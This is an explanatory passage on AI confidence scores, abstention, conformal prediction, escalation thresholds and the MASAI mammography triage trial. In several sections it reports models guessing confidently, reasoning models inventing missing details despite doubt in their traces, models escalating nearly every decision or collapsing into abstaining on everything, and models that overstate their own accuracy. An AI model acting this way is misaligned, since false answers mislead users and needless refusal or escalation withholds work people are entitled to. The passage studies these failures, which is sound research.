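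A system can also answer a question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers give the same date, its confidence in that date is 70%. Open-ended answers rarely match word for word, so software has to group them by meaning, often with another call to a model. Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a version that takes three calls to the model instead of one. For each of the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, the model answered twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. With Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of questions to 9%, and right answers from 71% to 61%. With GPT-5, wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and right answers from 49% to 42%. The check cannot catch an error that the model makes every time.

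Another source of evidence is the model's *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token. A *probe* is a small formula that uses these numbers to estimate the chance that the answer is right. It adds almost no computation, but fitting it requires access to the model's internals and a set of answers marked right or wrong. A *classifier* is more powerful, but the operator has to train and run two large models. It is a second language model that works like the assessors described earlier, except that it sees the answer as well as the question.

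Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, compared four of these methods on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, after deleting relevant paragraphs from many questions. They then tested each method on HotpotQA and six other datasets. In their results, discrimination of 0.5 is no better than chance, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate.

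| Method | Discrimination, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Discrimination, other datasets | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

Token probability ranked the answers best but was badly overconfident, though recalibration could largely correct this. It did much worse on mathematics, where its discrimination was 0.52 for a model that Damani and colleagues trained on mathematical problems, compared with 0.78 for the classifier. They explain that a reasoning model usually reaches its answer in the reasoning trace, so it gives the tokens of the final answer a probability near 1 whether or not the answer is right. The probe and the classifier had learned how the model fails on one kind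 of question, and their calibration error more than tripled on other kinds.

A system could check whether an input resembles its training data before trusting any confidence score. Common detectors flag an input if the model's prediction is uncertain or its activations are far from those for the training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither property is the same as being unfamiliar. For example, an image model trained to tell cats from dogs may be uncertain about a blurred photograph of a dog, although dogs are familiar, and may confidently label a fox as a dog. Its activations for a dog in an odd pose may also be further from those for the training examples than its activations for the fox. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data did not solve this problem. Even a perfect detector would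 miss the errors a model makes on familiar inputs.

### Answering only above a cut-off

*Selective prediction* turns a confidence score into a decision to answer or abstain. The system ranks cases by confidence and answers only those above a cut-off. Suppose a clerk has checked 100 past decisions by a refund agent. The agent was 95% confident in 40 of them and got 1 wrong. It was 85% confident in 30 and got 3 wrong, 70% confident in 20 and got 6 wrong, and 50% confident in 10 and got 5 wrong. The clerk can work out what each cut-off would have done:

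| Lowest confidence answered | Share answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 15 | 15% | 0 |
| 70% | 90% | 10 | 11% | 5 |
| 85% | 70% | 4 | 6% | 19 |
| 95% | 40% | 1 | 2.5% | 46 |

A *risk-coverage curve* plots an agent's error rate on the cases it answers against the share of cases it answers. Suppose an agent would get 15% of cases wrong if it answered all of them. If its confidence were useless, the curve would stay flat at 15%. If it were more confident in every right decision than in any wrong one, the error rate would be zero until it answered more than 85% of cases. The curve depends only on how the agent's confidence ranks its decisions, so a consistently overconfident agent can have the same curve as a well-calibrated one. Calibration matters when an operator has to choose a confidence cut-off without a record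 of checked decisions.

Raising the cut-off from 85% to 95% prevents three errors but also withholds 27 correct decisions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious an error is and how much work it takes for a person to handle the withheld cases. The clerk should also be wary of the last row, which rests on a single error in 40 decisions. An agent with a true error rate of 10% would do at least that well about 8% of the time by luck.

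The overall error rate can fall while the rate for some customers rises. Suppose ten of the 100 requests are in a foreign currency and the agent gets three of those wrong. If only two of the ten reach 95% confidence, and one of those is wrong, the higher cut-off raises the error rate on the foreign requests it answers from 30% to 50%, while the overall rate falls to 2.5%. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstention can widen these gaps, though it can still work well for models that start out equally accurate across groups. In *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021), as a model predicting patients' annual medical charges declined more cases, its predictions improved for women, the majority group, and got worse for men.

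### Conformal prediction

A cut-off that worked on past cases may not work on future ones. *Conformal prediction* produces a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

The operator starts with calibration examples, which are cases with known answers that the model has not trained on. Each example gets a score for how badly the right answer fits the model's output, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. With n examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the operator sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This score is the cut-off q̂. For a new case x, the system outputs every answer y whose score s is no higher:

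C(x) = { y : s(x, y) ≤ q̂ }

With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q̂ is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.8, the set contains every answer with a model probability of at least 20%. Suppose a refund agent gives "approve" 75%, "pay part" 15% and "refuse" 10%. Only "approve" is in the set, so the agent can act. If the probabilities are instead 45%, 35% and 20%, all three answers are in the set and the agent should abstain.

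A conformal prediction set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. According to the survey *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), this holds for any model and any distribution of data, provided the calibration examples and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning equally probable in any order. With 99 calibration examples, the new case's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Independent draws from a stable stream of requests are exchangeable. The condition fails if the calibration examples are last year's domestic refunds and the new case is a foreign refund from this year. The operator also needs at least 19 calibration examples for a useful 95% guarantee, because with fewer, a formula in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024)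 gives a set containing every possible answer.

An agent with a 90% guarantee can be wrong more than 10% of the time when it acts. Suppose that 60 of 100 sets contain one answer, so the agent acts, and the other 40 contain all three possible answers. Those 40 sets always include the correct answer, so all ten permitted misses can fall among the 60 cases in which the agent acts, an error rate of 17%.

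The guarantee is also an average across cases. If a system's sets contain the right answer for all of 90 domestic requests and none of ten foreign ones, its coverage is still 90%. Operators can calibrate separately for each group they think of if they have enough examples of each. But *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a 2021 proof that no method can guarantee exact coverage for every kind of case without assumptions about the data.

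When conditions change, coverage can fall for everyone. *C-GRPO* (2026) gives a lower limit:

coverage ≥ 1 − δ − ε − 1/(n + 1)

Here δ is the permitted miss rate, and ε is the distance between the old and new distributions of cases, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. With many calibration examples, an ε of 0.2 reduces a 90% guarantee to roughly 70%. In the paper's test, a model calibrated on school mathematics stayed well above its limit on difficult science questions. But operators seldom know ε in advance.

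Coverage can also fall when the model's settings change, even if the cases stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight models under 12 configurations, varying the temperature and numerical precision. They found that tests using the same settings for calibration and use can substantially overstate the coverage users get after the settings change. A company that compresses its model to save money may therefore need to recalibrate it.

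One remedy for new kinds of cases is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble them. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) improved coverage this way on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. Reweighting does not help if the question is the same but the model's behaviour has changed. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* describes such a failure, in which social pressure changes the model's answers.

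### The argument that tests reward guessing

A confidence estimate is of little use if a model has learned to answer even when its confidence is low. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that current training and testing encourage this. They use *hallucination* to mean a plausible but false statement.

The argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. A model that generates only true statements could also be used to sort true statements from false ones, by checking which it is likely to produce. Generating true statements is therefore at least as hard as sorting them. Leaving out some correction terms, the paper proves that

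rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors

Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has never seen. The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many are missing. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

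Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Suppose Model A says "I don't know" when it is unsure, and Model B is identical except that it guesses. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, Model B scores higher. Kalai and colleagues (2026) examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal.

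The remedy they propose is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right can expect this score if it answers:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Suppose a system earns 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining, and loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If it has probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t). Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t, so t is the break-even confidence. A penalty of 1 point makes it 50%, 3 points 75%, and 9 points 90%. With no penalty, t is 0, and guessing raises the expected score whenever the system has any chance of being right.

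Penalizing wrong answers can reverse the ranking of two models. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and almost never abstained. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, but with a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When the researchers told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% compared with 20.2%. The agreement check described above also lowered accuracy for all four models tested, so a developer competing on accuracy would reject it, but it raised all their scores once the questions stated a penalty.

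### Objections and replies

Critics dispute how much of the problem comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of ability and poor incentives as causes but do not separate the two experimentally. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) attributes the problem to the architecture. It argues that a model that predicts text has no mechanism for detecting when an answer lacks a basis, so it cannot determine when to abstain, whatever a benchmark rewards.

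The agreement check's results count against the strongest version of this objection. If a model's behaviour held no information about when it was wrong, the check would have removed similar proportions of right and wrong answers. With GPT-5, it removed about two thirds of the wrong answers and one seventh of the right ones. The objection still applies to errors that a model makes consistently.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that new grading rules affect training rewards only where a benchmark is also used as training data. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real requests.

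Models also do not reliably follow a confidence threshold stated in the question. In the 2026 SimpleQA tests, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 abstained more as the stated penalty for wrong answers rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

Moon found a weaker response to the threshold in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the threshold at 75%, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% of questions. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was correct, leaving only two numbers to compare. A high abstention rate is therefore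 not evidence that a model bases its decision to abstain on how likely it is to be correct.

An operator can avoid this problem by applying the threshold in ordinary software outside the model, where raising it never increases the share of questions answered. The result still depends on the quality of the confidence score. When Moon calibrated P(True) on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at a 75% threshold than the simple "I abstain" instruction.

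### Tests of abstention

Lack of knowledge is only one reason to abstain. A question may have no known answer, rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of these and other kinds. One question asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. To create unanswerable mathematics and science questions, the team deleted the background from existing problems, leaving only the final question.

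The benchmark counts a response as an abstention if it expresses uncertainty, asks for clarification or points out what is wrong with the question, so it measures something broader than declining to answer. The language model that judged the responses was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

In these tests of 20 models, including GPT-4o and o1, larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Reasoning training made abstention worse. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1, abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, the subjects their training had emphasised. Letting s1 reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

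The reasoning models often invented the missing details. They expressed doubt in their traces but still gave definite final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewards for correct answers are responsible. Tülu 3's developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training, and abstention fell after the stage that rewards answers a program can verify. A system prompt describing when not to answer increased abstention without causing many abstentions on answerable questions, though the researchers doubt that it addresses the underlying weakness.

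Later models have shown the same pattern in robotics. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six frontier models on 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction to a robot. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the instruction referred to an object that was not in the image, but only 2.6% of the time when it could refer to more than one object. In the GPT-5.4 family, more reasoning effort again reduced abstention.

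On factual questions, by contrast, the newest models have improved greatly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The best model at the time, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026, removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads it with a net score of 67, answering 79% of questions correctly and about 12% wrongly.

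Much of this improvement comes from greater knowledge. Fable 5.2 still gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest figure of any model, at 4%. But a model can have a low figure without much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has the third lowest at 8%, and a model that always declined would score zero, so a buyer needs to see this figure alongside accuracy.

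Operators can also test how a model behaves at the limits of its knowledge by asking it about things that do not exist. *PhantomBench* (2026) found that a model's behaviour on invented concepts reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. Testers can therefore anticipate failures on rare concepts without knowing which facts are missing from the training data.

### Training for calibrated confidence

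Reasoning training usually rewards a right answer with 1 point and a wrong one with 0, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound derivation. Damani and colleagues' method, called RLCR, adds a penalty for misjudged confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with probability p of being right, the expected reward is

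p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore receives the most reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. Without the first term, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive as much reward as a right answer with 100% confidence, a loophole in some earlier methods.

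On HotpotQA, calibration error was 0.03 after RLCR, compared with 0.37 after ordinary reasoning training. Discrimination rose from 0.50 to 0.69, and accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other datasets, calibration error fell from 0.46 to 0.21 and accuracy was about two points higher. One variant was trained to imitate examples of reasoning about uncertainty before it was trained on mathematics. It had the best calibration of the mathematics models, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 52.5% after ordinary training.

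Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found that the loss of accuracy also varies by model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model had 59.5% accuracy on mathematics after ordinary reasoning training and 52.1% after RLCR. Lee and Lee's own method asks the model to rate its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalizes confidence in reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, and any gap between the two ratings when the answer is right. With this method, accuracy was 56.7% and calibration was slightly better than with RLCR.

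Better calibration does not always make errors easier to find. On subjects other than mathematics, Lee and Lee's method reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.50 to 0.16 but raised discrimination only from 0.50 to 0.54, barely above chance. Discrimination rose more in the newer Qwen3-8B, from 0.55 to 0.69.

Developers can also reward abstention directly, but the model may then learn to abstain on every question. A common training algorithm generates a group of responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, a model that is right half the time loses an average of 1 point per answer, so abstaining scores better and becomes more common. Once every response in the group is an abstention, the scores are all equal and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce. The model then stops improving,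 even on questions it could have learned to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this collapse and notes that other researchers had already run into an "abstention trap" in practice. RLCR avoids the trap because the model answers every question during training, and the operator chooses a confidence cut-off afterwards.

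## Deciding when to pass a case to a human

An operator who has a usable confidence score still has to decide how low the score must be before a person takes the case. The right threshold depends on how much effort a review takes, how much harm an error does, how often the reviewer is right, and how many cases are already waiting.

### The break-even confidence

Suppose an agent's decision has probability p of being right. A review costs c, an error that takes effect costs L, and for now the reviewer always finds the right answer. Escalating costs c in every case. Acting costs nothing when the decision is right and L when it is wrong, which averages (1 − p) × L. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

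c < (1 − p) × L

Dividing both sides by L and rearranging gives the rule:

escalate if p < 1 − c/L

The threshold is 1 minus the review cost divided by the error cost, so it depends only on their ratio. If an error costs twice as much as a review, the threshold is 50%. It rises to 75% if an error costs 4 times as much, 95% at 20 times and 99% at 100 times.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive this rule for language-model agents. They prove that if the agent's estimates of p are calibrated, the rule's threshold has a lower expected cost than any other. They also show that a consistent bias shifts the effective threshold. If an agent's estimates are all 5 percentage points too high and it escalates when they fall below 95%, it escalates only when the true p is below 90%.

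The rule goes back to Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which described the best way for a pattern-recognition system to reject doubtful inputs and how its error rate depends on the share it rejects. Later research gave each rejection a fixed penalty c and each error a penalty of 1. According to Mozannar and Sontag (2020), *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, the system should then predict only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. This is the rule above with L set to 1.

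*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule gives the best trade-off only when the probability estimates are correct, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. An insurer could set a higher threshold for the types of claim on which its model tends to be overconfident.

The cost of an error can also differ between cases. Suppose a wrong refund loses an airline the whole amount and a review costs $5. The threshold is then 50% for a $10 refund, 95% for a $100 refund and 99% for a $500 refund. Few agents can show that they are right more than 99% of the time, so the fixed $500 limit in the earlier airline example reasonably approximates the rule.

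### A worked example

An insurer receives 1,000 claims a day. Its AI system decides 700 of them with 99% accuracy, 200 with 90% accuracy and 100 with 60% accuracy, so the expected errors are 7, 20 and 40. An error costs 100 and a review costs 5, so the threshold for passing a claim to a human is 95% accuracy.

Reviewing the 700 easiest claims costs 3,500 and prevents errors worth 700. Reviewing the middle group costs 1,000 and prevents errors worth 2,000, and reviewing the hardest group costs 500 and prevents errors worth 4,000. The rule therefore sends only the middle and hardest groups, 300 claims in total, to reviewers. The table compares this with other arrangements.

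| Arrangement | Reviews a day | Errors that take effect | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 67 | 6,700 |
| Perfect review of every claim | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Review below 95% confidence | 300 | 7 | 2,200 |
| The same rule, but time for only 150 reviews | 150 | 22 | 2,950 |
| The same rule, but the AI rates the middle group at 96% | 100 | 27 | 3,200 |
| The same rule, but reviewers miss 30% of the AI's errors | 300 | 25 | 4,000 |

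With time for only 150 reviews, the insurer does best to review all 100 of the hardest claims and 50 from the middle group.

An overestimate of six points on the middle group adds 1,000 to the daily cost because it moves 200 claims across the threshold. An overestimate of 20 points on the hardest group would add nothing, since a claim rated at 80% still goes to a reviewer. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold. Underestimates can also raise the cost. If the AI rated its 700 easiest claims at 94%, it would escalate everything, and the daily cost would rise to 5,000.

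### Reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers miss some errors, partly because of automation bias. If they catch a share d of the AI's errors and never overturn a correct decision, a review prevents an average loss of d × (1 − p) × L, and the threshold becomes 1 − c/(d × L). For reviewers who catch 70% of errors, the threshold falls from 95% to about 93%. The insurer should still review the same 300 claims, though the reviews save less money. If reviewers caught fewer than half of the errors, the threshold would drop below 90% and reviewing the middle group would cost more than it saved.

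A reviewer who decides each case afresh can also get wrong a case that the AI had right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the threshold for this situation:

escalate if p < q − c/L

If the reviewer's accuracy, q, is 97%, the insurer's threshold is 92%. In Shaikh's paper, the "senior" that takes the case is a larger AI model, but the arithmetic is the same for a human reviewer.

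Shaikh mainly studies when an agent should hand over a task it has already begun. Continuing uses more computation, which slightly raises the threshold for continuing when much of the task remains. But it also gives the agent evidence about whether it will succeed, which may prevent an unnecessary escalation. Shaikh proves that the best policy is a threshold that changes as the work proceeds, and that how far a real policy falls short of the ideal one depends on how well calibrated the agent's running estimate is. In a test on programming tasks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model could pass its work to a 7-billion-parameter one. Handing over partway through gave better results at equal cost than waiting to judge the finished answer.

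### Learning to defer

A reviewer's accuracy is rarely the same on every case. Reviewers may also struggle with the AI's hardest cases, or they may have information about them that the AI lacks. *Learning to defer* methods compare the model's likely error with the human's on each case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the name in *Predict Responsibly* and proved that Chow's kind of rejection is the special case in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case.

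One example is a model that detects melanoma and can pass a patient to a doctor. The model is poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, so a rule based only on the model's confidence would pass those cases on. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its doubt. If the doctor is especially good at a type of case, the model should pass those cases on even when it is fairly confident.

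With a review cost, the comparison becomes

escalate case x if q(x) − p(x) > c/L

where q(x) and p(x) are the human's and the model's chances of being right on that case. Suppose the insurer's reviewers get 98% of the middle group right but only 62% of the hardest claims, which turn on disputed medical histories. Reviewing one of the hardest claims adds two percentage points of accuracy, worth 2, and costs 5. Reviewing a middle claim adds eight points, worth 8. If reviewers have time for 100 claims and take the ones with the lowest AI confidence, the daily cost is 7,000, which is more than the 6,700 the insurer would pay with no review at all. If they take 100 middle claims, it is 6,400.

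Which cases a system passes on also affects fairness. Madras and colleagues point out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer to the doctor less often on that group's cases. They tested learning to defer with three kinds of simulated decision-maker: one that was accurate but ignored fairness, one that was strongly biased, and one that was unreliable on some groups. The combined system became more accurate, fairer or both, even with the biased and unreliable decision-makers. They used simulations because real decision data was hard to obtain, so the results show that the method can adapt to a known pattern of human error but not how well it works with people whose errors change.

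#### Training the two parts together

Mozannar and Sontag show that a system can perform poorly if it decides who takes each case by comparing the confidence of two separately trained models, one that does the task and one that predicts when the human will be right. In their example, the cases fall into two groups. The human is perfect on the larger one, and the model that does the task is too simple to fit both. Trained alone, it compromises between them and does badly on each. If it learned during training that the human would take the larger group, it could specialise in the smaller one, and the model and the human together would make far fewer errors.

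Their method treats "defer" as one more answer the model can give. The training data needs each case's right answer and the human's decision. For a case with right answer y, the training penalty is

−log P(y) − [human was right] × log P(defer)

where the bracket equals 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise. The penalty rewards the model for giving probability to the right answer and, on cases the human got right, to deferring as well. Mozannar and Sontag prove that a model that minimises this penalty makes the best possible choice between its own answer and the human's. If the model's best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the human has an 80% chance, the ideal outputs are 0.7/1.8 = 39% for that answer and 0.8/1.8 = 44% for "defer", so the model defers.

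The method needs a record of human decisions, which can be expensive to collect. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how researchers extended the approach to several experts from 2023 onwards. Using several experts adds to the expense because standard training asks every expert about every training case, as DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues point out in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025). Their algorithm chooses at most one expert to ask about each case, and it matched the accuracy of standard training with fewer than 40% of the expert queries. Madras and colleagues suggest that a company could train on decisions from many people, because human errors follow common patterns. However, a system trained that way would miss the strengths and weaknesses of the reviewer on duty.

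The best expert for a case can depend on what information the expert is given. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses an expert and a source of information together, such as extra details of a suspicious transaction. It picks the pair with the lowest expected loss from errors plus fees. An expert who would be a poor choice with the original file alone may be the best choice with one more document, if the fee for the document is less than the loss from the errors it prevents.

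### How language models decide to escalate

Developers often leave this decision to the agent, telling it to ask a human when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models from four families make this choice. In the main tasks, the models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. The right answers came from records of real human decisions.

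Each model made a prediction, then saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. In most runs the prompt contained a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had been approved. The researchers varied the stated accuracy and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line to the results and defined a model's *implicit threshold* as the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

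| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its decisions even if they were certain to be right. Rearranging the break-even formula gives the cost ratio each threshold implies. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error cost about twice as much as a review, and GPT-5-nano as if it cost about 11 times as much. If applied strictly to the insurer's claims, a threshold of 53% would escalate nothing and one above 100% would escalate everything. A company that replaced one OpenAI model with the other could therefore greatly change its reviewers' workload without changing the instructions.

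None of these thresholds was wrong in itself, because the prompts in this part of the study did not give the costs. The thresholds are also approximate, since several models escalated more at some higher accuracies than at lower ones. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold, so an operator has to measure it for each model.

The researchers then removed the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. In 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%), the model behaved as if it were more accurate than it was. Averages could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment. A model's estimate also did little to predict its threshold for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B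 had the highest estimate, averaging 97%, but still escalated most of the time.

#### Prompting and fine-tuning

Telling a model how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating helped, mainly when the model could also reason at length. The researchers added a sentence saying that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means the model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They scored how often the model made the choice with the lower expected loss, given the accuracy stated in the hint.

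| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone did not help Qwen3.5-9B because it made the model escalate less often, even when it should have. With both changes, the model still made the wrong choice about one time in five, although the prompt contained both numbers it needed.

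Fine-tuning removed almost all of these mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that showed it how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result is above 1. With 91% accuracy and a ratio of 20, for example, the result is 0.09 × 20 = 1.8, so the model should escalate. The trained model made the right choice on essentially every test case, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

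The model got that near-perfect score only when it was told the accuracy. When the researchers removed the hint, the model followed the same steps with an invented figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and its score fell to about 84%. Even that score overstates the model's ability, because at some ratios the exact figure doesn't affect the choice. At a ratio of 50, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads to escalation, and at a ratio of 2, any of them leads to action. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold of 75% is at the edge of the invented range, the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time.

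The training taught the model to do the calculation but not to recognise its own errors. An operator who knows the accuracy for each type of case can do the same calculation in one line of ordinary code. Without those accuracy figures, the operator needs one of the methods of estimating confidence described earlier, checked against cases with known answers.

### Deciding which scans need a second reader

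Breast cancer screening offers some of the best evidence on how AI triage affects real outcomes. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram, although most women screened do not have cancer and many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could choose which mammograms a second radiologist should read.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues used software called Transpara to give each scan in the AI-supported group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans with scores from 1 to 9, and two read scans with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 and above the software also marked suspicious areas. When the software failed to produce a score, which happened for 0.8% of women, the scan received the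 standard two readings. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

An early safety analysis covered 39,996 women in the AI group and found that the score separated the scans well:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

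The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers that screening found. A second reading of the 30,464 lowest-risk scans could have found very few more cancers unless the first readers were missing many in those scans. The table cannot rule that out because it does not include missed cancers. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

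The full trial enrolled 105,934 women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000 women) and 262 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group. The false alarm rate was almost the same in both groups.

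The follow-up was also reassuring. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer received a clear result. In *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University announced "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The statistical range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the result meets the trial's standard of no more than a 20% increase but does not establish a reduction.

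It is unclear from the trial how much of the benefit came from triage. Removing second readings saves work but does not find more cancers, so the extra detections probably came from the marks and scores that the radiologists saw. At least one human read every scan, so the results do not show that AI could safely clear low-risk scans alone. All the readings were done at one centre, with one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. Overdiagnosis is a particular concern because the AI group had 68 cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts or glands where they began, compared with 45 in the other group.

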